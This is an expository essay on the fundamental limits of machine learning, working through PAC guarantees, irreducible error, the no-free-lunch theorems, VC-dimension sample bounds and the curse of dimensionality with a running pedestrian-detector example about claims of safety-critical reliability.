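# Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning and What They Mean for Claims of Reliability

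## Learning guarantees and what makes a limit fundamental

In machine learning, engineers make software by giving example data to a *learner* rather than writing out the rules for a task. A learner is any procedure that takes a finite set of data and returns either a predictor, which answers questions about new inputs, or a generative model, which produces new text or images. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how well learners can work. Some of its results are guarantees that, with a given amount of data, the error will not exceed a given level. Others are limits, and a limit is fundamental when it applies to every learner, whatever its architecture or size.

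Much of the field's present form comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he wanted a model of learning that would clarify what can be learned, as computability theory had done for what can be computed. The question matters in practice for safety-critical systems, whose failure can harm people, property or the environment, because somebody has to vouch for them before they go into use.

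### A pedestrian detector

A pedestrian detector decides, from one reading of a car's sensors, whether a pedestrian is ahead. The reading is the input, and "pedestrian" or "clear" is the answer. The *distribution* is the set of probabilities with which readings and correct answers occur together in a given setting, such as the streets of one city by day. The learner has no direct access to the distribution, only to a sample of readings with their correct answers. The standard theory makes the *i.i.d. assumption* that every example in the sample comes from the same distribution, independently of the others. Consecutive frames of one video violate this assumption, because a pedestrian in one frame is almost certainly in the next.

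The *risk* of a predictor is the probability that it answers wrongly on a new example from the distribution. Its *training error* is the share of the sample that it gets wrong. Engineers can compute the training error exactly, but they care about the risk, and the two can differ greatly. The standard example, from *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), is a predictor that stores the sample, repeats the stored answer for any input in it, and gives one fixed answer to everything else. Its training error is zero, but a detector built this way, with "clear" as the fixed answer, would miss every pedestrian whose sensor reading did not exactly match a stored one.

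The usual remedy is to fix in advance a *hypothesis class*, the set of predictors the learner can choose from. For the detector, this might be every setting of the weights in one particular neural network. This restriction is a form of *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one predictor over another that fits the data equally well.

### Probably approximately correct

Valiant explained his kind of guarantee with an urn. It holds a huge number of marbles of S different kinds, in unknown proportions, and someone wants to draw enough marbles to see kinds that together make up at least 99% of the urn. No number of draws makes this certain, but Valiant's formula shows that 200 × (S + ln 100) draws make it 99% probable, which is 2,921 draws for ten kinds. This number holds for any proportions, but calculating it requires knowing S. If every marble is different, a small sample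 reveals almost nothing about the rest.

Under the modern version, the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, the risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Valiant used one parameter for both bounds and remarked that two would be more precise. Suppose ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, and a hundred teams each collect their own sample on the same streets and train their own detector. On average, at least 95 of them will get a detector with an error rate of at most 1% on new readings. The other teams' detectors may be much worse, and the guarantee provides no way to identify them. So δ bounds the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a worse detector, and ε bounds the error rate on the road otherwise. Neither can be zero in general, because a random sample may be unrepresentative, and even a good one will miss some fine detail of the distribution.

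For a finite hypothesis class the proof takes a few lines, and it is worth following because it exposes the assumptions. Suppose that some predictor in the class makes no errors at all, and that the learner returns one with zero training error. Call a predictor bad if its risk exceeds ε. The chance that a given bad predictor gets m independent examples all right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). If the class has |H| members, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| times that. Setting the product equal to δ gives

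m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

With a million candidate predictors and both ε and δ at 0.01, 1,843 examples suffice. Cutting δ to 0.001 raises the figure only to 2,073, but cutting ε to 0.001 raises it to 18,421. Improving accuracy therefore takes far more data than improving confidence, which suggests it will be hard to guarantee the failure rates below one in a billion that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives as the expectation for critical subsystems.

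The guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning it holds for every possible distribution. But the proof multiplies probabilities, which requires the examples to be independent, and it assumes that the training examples and the conditions on the road follow the same distribution. If the detector is trained in one city by day and then used in another at night, ε no longer bounds its error there. Such a difference between the training data and the conditions of use is called a *distribution shift*. The National Academies report says more generally that statistical guarantees "make assumptions that are violated in practice".

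### Where the error comes from

The assumption of a flawless predictor somewhere in the class is also hard to defend for a pedestrian detector. Without it, risk splits into three parts:

risk = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error.

*Irreducible error* remains even for the best conceivable predictor, because the input does not determine the answer. *Approximation error* is the extra risk of the best predictor in the hypothesis class, and *estimation error* is the further risk from failing to find that predictor with the available data. (Some authors, including Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, count irreducible error as part of approximation error.) If the best conceivable detector errs on 0.5% of readings, the best in the class on 2%, and the trained one on 5%, then the three errors are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 percentage points, respectively. More data of the same kind can bring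 the trained detector's error down towards 2%, but not below it. A richer class might lower the 2%, but it usually makes the best predictor in the class harder to find.

Irreducible error is the simplest limit to prove. Suppose that a sensor reading comes from a pedestrian 98% of the time and from something else, perhaps a poster at a bus stop, the other 2%. The reading is identical in both cases, so a predictor has to treat them identically. If it answers "pedestrian" it errs 2% of the time, and if it answers "clear" it errs 98% of the time. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss gives an error rate in between. No predictor, however it was built, can err on less than 2% of these readings. The irreducible error of the whole task is the smaller of the two probabilities for each reading, averaged over all readings. If one reading in ten is ambiguous in this way and the rest leave no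 doubt about the right answer, the irreducible error is 0.2%.

Risk weights a false alarm and a missed pedestrian equally, although any car maker would treat the miss as worse. If a reading comes from a pedestrian only 2% of the time, the predictor with the lowest risk outputs "clear" and misses every pedestrian who produces that reading. A designer can weight misses more heavily so that the car brakes, which also causes many false alarms. The new weighting changes which answer is best, but the reading is just as ambiguous as before.

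Irreducible error is irreducible only relative to what the sensors measure. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) attributes this error to classes that overlap in the data rather than to faults in the classifier's design, and a new measurement can separate overlapping classes. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely once a second is added. A thermal camera might do the same for the pedestrian and the poster. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. The improvement also holds only on average. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification under uncertainty, notes that an extra feature can make particular cases less certain than they looked before.

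The lowest achievable error is hard to determine because the true probabilities are unknown. Estimating it from disagreement among human judges can be misleading, as *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows. The paper used a set of small photographs, each labeled by about fifty people. The estimate based on their votes was higher than the 0.05% error that a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, actually achieved on a two-class version of the task. The voters had seen shrunken images, while the official labels were in effect based on the full-size originals, so the votes overstated the uncertainty in those labels.

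The same paper warns against relying on *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated detector assigns a 90% chance of a pedestrian to a set of readings, 90% of them contain one. But if 5% of all readings contain a pedestrian, a detector that returns "5%" every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Estimating the irreducible error from its output would give 5%, even if each reading contained enough information to determine whether a pedestrian was present.

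### The test for a fundamental limit

An *upper bound* is a proof that at least one learner, sometimes a specific one, performs at least as well as a stated level. The PAC guarantee for finite classes is an upper bound because it caps the risk. A *lower bound* is a proof that no learner can perform better than a stated level under stated assumptions. Only lower bounds can be fundamental limits, and the theorem must cover every learner and state its assumptions.

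*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives a result that qualifies as a fundamental limit. For any infinite hypothesis class and any learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which the expected risk exceeds the best achievable within the class by at least e^(−ψ(n)) for infinitely many sample sizes n, where ψ(n) grows more slowly than n. Loosely, no algorithm can guarantee exponentially fast convergence to the best predictor on every distribution. A fundamental limit need not be severe, and this one is mild because an almost exponential rate would still be excellent in practice.

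In this theorem, the distribution is chosen to make a particular algorithm fail, so the theorem leaves open whether that algorithm does badly on the streets of an actual city. The 98% example is a stronger kind of result because it fixes one distribution and limits every predictor on it. People who cite impossibility results often treat the weaker form as if it were the stronger.

A weakness of one architecture is not a fundamental limit. Suppose a detector places each object on a plane by two measurements, the outside temperature and how much warmer the object is than the road. Pedestrians are warmer than the road on a cold night, but may be cooler than the asphalt on a scorching afternoon. They then occupy two opposite corners of the plane and other objects occupy the remaining two, so no straight line separates the groups. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that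 for any four points in the plane, there is some labelling that no straight line can produce. This theorem applies only to straight lines. A small neural network with a hidden layer can separate the two groups, so the failure was approximation error that disappeared when the model class changed.

Loose upper bounds cause more confusion. Zhao gives a formula that caps the gap between risk and training error for all the predictors in a finite class at once. A network with a million weights, each stored in 64 bits, has at most 2^64,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 training images and δ at 0.01, the formula gives a risk at most 21 above the training error. Risk can never exceed 1, so the bound is valid but gives no information. Zhao notes that networks with far more weights than training examples often do well on new data, so a bound this loose is no evidence that a network will fail.

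*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Nagarajan and Kolter that, in deep learning, any bound that covers every model in a class at once must be uninformative if the class is fixed in advance, because the class includes models that only memorise noise. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) objects that such bounds only cap the error from above, and that the 2019 result depends on predictors whose training error is *higher* than their risk, which is the harmless direction. On either reading, the result limits a method of proof, and other methods do give informative bounds. PAC-Bayes bounds, which loosen as the data move a learner further from a preference fixed beforehand, have been informative for networks that read handwritten digits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) seeks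 informative bounds for trained networks without altering the networks.

### Ways around a limit

A fundamental limit rests on stated assumptions, so anyone who can change one of them may escape it. The four main ways to do this are to assume more, collect different data, abstain from some predictions, and claim less.

Assuming more means ruling out some distributions in advance, for instance by supposing, as in the finite-class proof, that a good predictor exists in a small class. The safety claim then depends partly on this assumption, and even if the assumption is false, the training data may not show it.

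Collecting different data can resolve uncertainty that more of the same data cannot. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a simple example that has two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals the same hidden bit. Even a billion examples from region 0 leave the label in region 1 a 50/50 guess, while a single example from region 1 determines it. If the training data include region 1 only rarely, finding such an example can take a large sample. When one example in 100,000 comes from region 1, a sample of 10,000 will contain none about nine times in ten.

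A detector can also *abstain* by declining to answer or handing the case to a person or a backup system. In the earlier example, where one reading in ten was ambiguous, a detector that abstained on exactly those readings would have no irreducible error on the rest. The National Academies report describes a vehicle that detects something unfamiliar, slows down and leaves more room. Abstention depends on determining whether the training data cover a new input well, which is difficult with existing methods, according to the report.

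Learning theorists most often get around these limits by claiming less. A maker can narrow the *operational domain*, the declared conditions under which the system is supposed to work, or weaken the guarantee. *Agnostic* PAC learning drops the assumption of a flawless predictor and guarantees only that the risk will be within ε of the best in the class. For a million candidates, with ε and the failure probability δ both at 0.01, the bound in *Understanding Machine Learning* rises from 1,843 examples to about 382,000. The guarantee is also relative, so if the best detector in the class misjudges 20% of readings, one that misjudges 21% still meets it.

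## No-free-lunch theorems and the need for assumptions

The PAC guarantee depends on a hypothesis class that somebody chose in advance. The no-free-lunch theorems prove that no learner can skip this choice and still work on every problem given enough data. One version averages performance over all possible problems, while another shows that every learner does badly on some problem, and the two have different consequences for practice.

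### Averaging over every problem

Suppose a crude pedestrian detector measures only whether an object is warm, whether it is upright and whether it is moving. These three yes-or-no measurements give eight possible inputs, each assumed to have one correct answer. The training data cover five of them. Two warm, upright objects, one still and one moving, were pedestrians. Three cold objects (upright and still, low and still, low and moving) were not.

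The rules "warm objects are pedestrians" and "warm upright objects are pedestrians" both fit these data perfectly. They disagree about warm low objects, which could be dogs or fallen cyclists. The table lists the eight possible sets of correct labels for the three unseen inputs and how many mistakes each rule would make for each set.

| Cold, upright, moving | Warm, low, still | Warm, low, moving | Mistakes by "warm" | Mistakes by "warm and upright" |
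|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | clear | 2 | 0 |
| clear | clear | pedestrian | 1 | 1 |
| clear | pedestrian | clear | 1 | 1 |
| clear | pedestrian | pedestrian | 0 | 2 |
| pedestrian | clear | clear | 3 | 1 |
| pedestrian | clear | pedestrian | 2 | 2 |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | clear | 2 | 2 |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | 1 | 3 |

Each rule makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. A learner that reversed either rule on the unseen inputs would also make 12. For any unseen input, the eight rows form pairs that differ only in that input's answer, so any prediction for it is right in exactly one row of each pair. The same eight completions are possible for each of the 32 labellings of the five seen inputs, so the average error rate over all 256 labellings is also one half.

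A *target function* gives the correct answer for every input, and the *off-training-set error* is the error on inputs that the training data do not contain. Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that every learner has the same off-training-set error when averaged uniformly over all target functions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved a version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* in which this average error is (k − 1)/k for k possible answers, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 90% for questions with ten possible answers.

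Wolpert gives the example of *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learners. Engineers train each candidate on part of the data, test it on the rest and keep the one with the lowest error. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the highest error. Loosely speaking, each method outperforms the other on the same number of targets.

The theorem depends on how one counts errors. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) restricts it to "homogeneous" loss functions, which roughly means that every answer has the same loss when averaged over the possible truths. This condition fails if a missed pedestrian counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. On a uniform average, a detector that always answers "pedestrian" then has a loss of 0.5 per reading, and one that always answers "clear" has a loss of 5. This difference is a free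 lunch of a sort, but the better detector ignores its data completely.

Leaving out the seen inputs also matters. If they are counted and all eight inputs are equally common, either rule in the table has an average risk of 3/16, or about 19%, because it gets the five seen inputs right. A learner that contradicted its training data would do far worse. Wolpert leaves out the seen inputs to separate memory from generalisation. He treats off-training-set error as a tool for analysis and doesn't claim it is the right or wrong measure of performance. For a real camera, off-training-set error is usually close to the risk over all inputs, since almost every image is new.

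### The worst case

The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a version that does not put weights on problems. For any learner that answers yes-or-no questions, and any sample size m below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some predictor makes no errors but the learner's predictor has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The condition on m is rarely restrictive in practice, because even a ten-by-ten image of black-or-white pixels has about 10^30 possible inputs, and no training set will contain half of them.

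To prove it, pick 2m inputs, make them equally likely and consider every possible labelling. A sample of m examples leaves at least m inputs unseen. For any unseen input, pair up the labellings that agree everywhere else. Both labellings in a pair produce the same sample, so the learner gives the same answer, which is wrong for exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore errs on half of the unseen inputs. These make up at least half of the total, so its average risk is at least 1/4. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, so the learner's expected risk on it is at least 1/4.

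Since the expected risk is at least 1/4, the risk must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the risk reached 1/8 with probability p, the expected risk would be at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is below 1/4 whenever p is below 1/7. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, verified the whole proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, for a version with the risk strictly above 1/8. The bounds are this weak only because the sample may cover nearly half of the inputs. With a hundred times as many inputs as examples, the same argument raises the lower bound on the expected risk from 1/4 to 0.495.

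Both proofs use the same pairing, but they reach different conclusions. Wolpert's theorem shows that all learners perform equally well on average when every target has the same weight. The textbook proof uses averaging only to show that each learner has some problem on which it does badly, and that problem may differ from learner to learner. Another learner could solve it, for instance one whose hypothesis class contained only the perfect predictor for that problem.

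The worst-case version of the no-free-lunch theorem allows some learners to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite results by Gordon Belot on predicting sequences of binary outcomes. For every learner in that setting, there is another that does well in all the same cases and in some others, so no learner is best.

### Hume's problem of induction

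In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic does not, because past patterns could stop without contradiction. Past success does not either, because relying on it already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect the no-free-lunch theorems to the logical part of this argument, since for any learner there is a logically possible world in which it does badly. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has called the theorems a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think they only lead back to his original problem. Some philosophers think Hume asked for too much. Elliott Sober argues that although every induction needs some assumption, it does not follow that they all need the same one, the uniformity of nature. Samir Okasha finds many local assumptions less troubling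 than a single enormous one that nobody can test. Even so, each local assumption needs its own support, which will usually come from another induction.

### A world without structure

The obvious objection to Wolpert's average is that it describes a world in which nobody could learn anything. If every target is equally likely, the examples already seen give no information about the unseen inputs. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under a uniform assumption about its colours, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. All learners perform equally well on average in such a world, but this is little help in choosing which of them to use in ours.

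In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions. He never claimed that learners are equally good in practice. One result obtained with this tool is that a learner's expected performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. The formula for this performance combines a term that describes only the learner with a term that describes only the world. Knowing that problems are not uniformly distributed therefore does not show that a given learner suits them. As Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge, all learners perform equally well even on some non-uniform distributions.

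Wolpert also averages over all possible distributions of problems, and the learners again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the uniform assumption from problems to distributions of problems, and that Wolpert has to justify it. Their reply seems right as an answer to the claim that all learners are equivalent. But a manufacturer who says a detector is reliable is making a positive claim, and saying that the world has structure is not enough to support it. The manufacturer has to say what that structure is and why this detector fits it.

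### Occam's razor

Lattimore and Hutter try to specify what structure to assume in a way that would suit every subject. They start from Occam's razor, the principle that simple explanations deserve more weight than complicated ones. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can produce a million ones in a row, while a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly need a program of about a million bits.

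Most strings, like the coin tosses, can barely be compressed. At most one in about 500 million can be shortened by 30 bits or more, so a uniform average over targets is almost entirely an average over patternless ones. Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform weighting with the *Solomonoff prior*, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. They prove that, under this prior, some learner has an expected error below 1/2, at least when it has seen all but a fixed number of a large set of inputs.

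The researchers who proved this result call it "extremely weak", and it does not show how far below 1/2 the error falls. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. Complexity also depends on the choice of programming language, which can matter a good deal for short strings.

Their own example of how simplicity can mislead is more useful for thinking about reliability. There are sixteen inputs, the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and the correct answer is always the first digit. A learner sees the eight inputs that begin with 0 and picks the simplest rule that fits them. That rule is likely to be "always answer 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If coin tosses decide which inputs the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule. So even when the truth is very simple, Occam's razor depends on a second assumption, about how the data were collected.

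Wolpert replies to Lattimore and Hutter that they have assumed a particular prior, which is consistent with his theorem. They would hardly deny this, since they defend the prior on philosophical grounds. The two sides disagree about whether Occam's razor is a good enough reason to assume that prior. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that learning theory justifies a preference for simplicity only relative to a chosen model.

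### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald build their whole reply to Wolpert on that idea. The theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone, they argue, but many standard methods need a model as well, meaning a hypothesis class or some other explicit statement of what the user assumes. *Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, picks the predictor with the fewest training errors, and it cannot start until somebody supplies a class to pick from. It makes little sense to ask whether the method is justified without a class. One can ask whether it makes good use of the class it gets, and for a finite class H and m independent examples the answer is

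expected risk − best risk in the class ≤ √(ln|H| / 2m).

With a million predictors and 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 2.6 percentage points for any distribution. By the same mathematics, a perverse method that picks the predictor with the *most* training errors ends up within 2.6 points of the worst in the class. This is a good reason to prefer the normal method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald know of no condition that would favour the perverse method, and think it highly implausible that anyone will find one.

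Wolpert's tie is compatible with this. If the labels are random and there are a very large number of inputs, every predictor in the class has a risk close to 1/2, so the best and the worst are nearly the same. Both guarantees still hold, but neither method predicts much better than chance.

Wolpert also objects that such guarantees fix the unknown target and average over samples that might have been drawn, whereas an engineer has one known sample and wants to know about the target. Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians have long disagreed about this, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not settle the dispute, but it matters for safety claims. A guarantee that at least 95 out of 100 teams will get a good detector does not mean that this team's detector has a 95% probability of being good. Drawing that conclusion requires an assumption about which targets are likely.

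Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the view also has a gap, since a model-relative guarantee justifies neither the model nor the i.i.d. assumption. Someone using decision trees of a fixed size at least knows what the model is, but it is much harder to separate the method from the model with deep neural networks. A network that can memorise random labels restricts very little as a hypothesis class, so its useful bias must come from elsewhere, and engineers cannot simply write that bias down and defend it.

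### How much structure real data have

Whether real problems share a structure that neural networks favour is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by compressing labels. A trained classifier can serve as a code for the correct labels, because a label takes fewer bits when the classifier assigns it a higher probability. The total length is the bits for the labels plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. If this total is well below the length of a plain list of the labels, which is about 3.3 bits per label for ten classes, the labels are almost certainly not random. The total was well below the length of a plain list for most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

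They then took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Such networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related. They still predicted well on these images, even though the arrangement of the pixels carried no information.

A bound based on how far each trained network could be compressed nearly matched its actual test error. Such a bound depends on the length of the predictor's own description rather than the size of the whole class. Using the size of the whole class gave the useless figure of 21 for the million-weight network discussed earlier. If that network compresses to 5,000 bits once trained, the same formula gives 0.19.

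Language models showed a similar bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020, assigned to them. The probability fell roughly exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did. Training does not explain all of this bias, because untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights, also produced simple binary sequences far more often than coin tosses would.

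In the same paper, Goldblum and colleagues question whether people need to match learners to problems by hand. If the best of 100 million models were chosen using 20,000 held-out examples, there would be a probability above 99% that its validation and test errors differed by less than 3.4 percentage points. The researchers also combined a small image network that did well on small datasets with a large one that did well on a big dataset, and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in decisions about how to build models.

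This is strong evidence against a common inference from the theorems, that every task needs its own specially designed learner, but much weaker evidence that any particular detector is reliable. The 3.4-point figure assumes that validation and test examples come from one distribution, and it would far exceed the failure rates that matter in a safety-critical system. A preference for simplicity also helps only where the truth is simple. In the table above, "warm" is a simpler rule than "warm and upright". The simpler rule makes the car brake for every warm low object, even if they are all dogs, while the more complicated rule makes it drive on even if they are fallen cyclists.

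### What survives

The theorems rule out any guarantee based on training data alone. The five examples in the table fit both rules equally well, so any reason to prefer one rule must come from outside the data, such as from physics, experience of dogs or a preference for short explanations. Good training results do not remove the need for such a reason. Wolpert showed that low training error, a large sample and a hypothesis class of low VC dimension (a measure of how rich the class is) do not, even together, imply that off-training-set error is probably low.

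Fresh test data can expose a bad assumption. If labels were random, a detector would get about half of its test readings wrong, and its chance of getting at least 990 out of 1,000 right would be below 10^−270. Passing such a test is therefore evidence that the labels have structure, but it supports a claim about other readings only if the engineers drew the test readings at random from the conditions in which the detector will be used. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a test confined to numbers that begin with 0 would reveal no errors in a rule that fails on all the rest.

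## How much training data accuracy requires

Once an engineer has chosen a hypothesis class, a learner needs enough examples to find a good predictor in it. For a finite class, the number of examples needed depends on how many predictors the class contains. Most classes used in practice are infinite, and some of those are very easy to learn. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure that works for both finite and infinite classes. This measure, called the *VC dimension*, depends on how many different sets of answers the predictors can give.

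### Shattering

Suppose a detector answers "pedestrian" for every object warmer than some threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, and each defines a different detector. For a single object, this class of detectors can produce both answers, because the threshold can be above or below the object's temperature. For two objects at different temperatures, it can produce only three of the four possible pairs of answers, because any detector that labels the cooler object a pedestrian also labels the warmer one a pedestrian.

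A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a predictor for every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, so it is 1 for the threshold detectors. Straight lines in the plane shatter any three points that are not on a single line, but they never shatter four, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers that use n measurements have a VC dimension of n + 1. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but one class built from sine waves has a single parameter and shatters sets of every size. No sample size guarantees learning in such a class, by the same argument as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

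### Hiding the rare cases

If some predictor in the class is perfect, the best learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. If none is, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best predictor in the class, it needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) describes both results as settled, meaning that the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor.

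Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved the main part of the first lower bound in their 1989 paper *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. They showed that every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples when ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100. Their proof uses a shattered set of d inputs, in which one common input has probability 1 − 8ε and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. For a pedestrian detector, the rare inputs might be people carrying ladders or wearing costumes.

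A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains on average (d − 1)/4 draws from the rare inputs, so it will usually miss at least half of them. Because the class shatters the set, every combination of answers for the missed inputs is still possible, so the learner gets half of them wrong on average, as in the no-free-lunch proof. That is at least a quarter of the rare inputs, so the learner's average risk is at least 2ε. The risk cannot exceed 8ε if the learner gets the common input right, so it must exceed ε with probability at least 1/7. The proof holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and can return a predictor from outside the class.

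Suppose a linear detector uses 999 measurements, so d is 1,000, and its maker wants ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. The formula gives 31,219 examples. A sample of that size will almost certainly miss half of the rare inputs, so the learner's chance of failing on the worst distribution is about 1/7 or more, far above the permitted 1/100. If ε were one in a billion, the bound would be about 31 billion examples.

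For the same case, a classical upper bound for any learner that fits its sample perfectly is about 171 million examples. Part of the gap comes from a logarithmic factor, which Hanneke (2015) removed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* by taking a majority vote among predictors trained on overlapping parts of the sample. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) show in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that a much simpler vote also works, among three predictors each trained on a separate third of the sample.

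### When no predictor is perfect

If some readings are ambiguous, the labels for each input behave like flips of a biased coin, and the learner must work out which side is more likely. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the share of heads typically varies by about 5 percentage points, and in 10,000 flips by about half a point. Detecting a bias one tenth as large therefore takes a hundred times as many flips, which is why the bound contains ε². The lower-bound proof assigns one such coin to each input in a shattered set, so the learner must judge d coins.

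Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, derived sharper constants for this case. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, their results imply that every learner given about 3.1 million examples has at least a 23.8% chance of missing the target on some distribution. With 24 million examples, the chance is still at least 1 in 64. They also found an error in a standard textbook's calculation that made its lower bound 4,096 times higher than the proof supports.

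The cost of ambiguity depends on how well the best predictor in the class does. If its error rate is L\*, the best learner's excess error on n examples is, up to a constant factor,

√(L\*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

The lower bound dates from the 1990s, and *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) constructs a learner that attains it for every value of L\*. If the best detector in the class errs on 2% of readings and ε is 0.001, the first term requires about 20 times as much data as the second. If it errs on only 0.1%, the two terms are about equal, so the ambiguity adds little. "Optimal" here refers to the order of growth, and the theorem's bound includes a constant factor of 200 million. With d = 1,000 and a perfect predictor in the class, the guaranteed error falls below 100% only after about 200 billion examples.

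All these lower bounds hold for every learner, but only on some distributions. Suppose pedestrians and other objects form two tight clusters, far apart in the space of 999 measurements. A learner that assigns each reading to the nearer cluster needs only one example from each, even though the class of linear detectors still has a VC dimension of 1,000. So the figure of 31,219 shows that 30,000 examples are too few to guarantee 0.1% error based on the VC dimension alone, but they may still be enough for a particular city.

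### The curse of dimensionality

Engineers may be unable to name a small class that contains a good predictor, and may prefer to assume only that the right answer changes smoothly with the input. This sounds like a modest assumption, but it leaves a great deal to learn. Consider a system that estimates a number, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, from D measurements. The *minimax rate* is the rate at which the best learner's worst-case error falls as the sample grows. For functions with smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded, the mean squared error falls in proportion to

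n^(−2s/(2s + D)).

*Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) credits this rate to a 1982 result by Charles Stone. The reason for the rate is similar to the reason rare inputs stay hidden. With D measurements, dividing the range of each into ten parts gives 10^D cells, and a smooth function can have a small bump or dip in each cell independently of the others. Examples from one cell therefore give no information about the bumps in the others.

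With s = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data for one measurement, about 3,200 times as much for ten, and 10^26 times as much for a hundred. This is the *curse of dimensionality*, and a cleverer method cannot remove it. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the only ways to avoid it are to assume a different kind of smoothness or some further structure.

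Real images do seem to have further structure. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets, which is the number of variables needed to describe their images, using the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 150,528 pixel values per image, but its estimated intrinsic dimension was between 26 and 43. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the estimate was between 7 and 13.

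Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects how much data a network needs. They used an image generator to make pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, and controlled the intrinsic dimension by fixing some of the generator's inputs. Networks needed more examples to reach a given test error when the intrinsic dimension was higher. Enlarging the pictures, which adds pixels but no new variation, made little or no difference. The pattern was less clear for real photographs, and they concluded that intrinsic dimension is only one influence on how much data a task needs.

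In the theory, the intrinsic dimension can replace D, which greatly reduces the amount of data required but still leaves it large. With s = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 million times as much data if the intrinsic dimension is 26, and about 560 billion times as much if it is 43. Low intrinsic dimension alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why networks learn so well from photographs.

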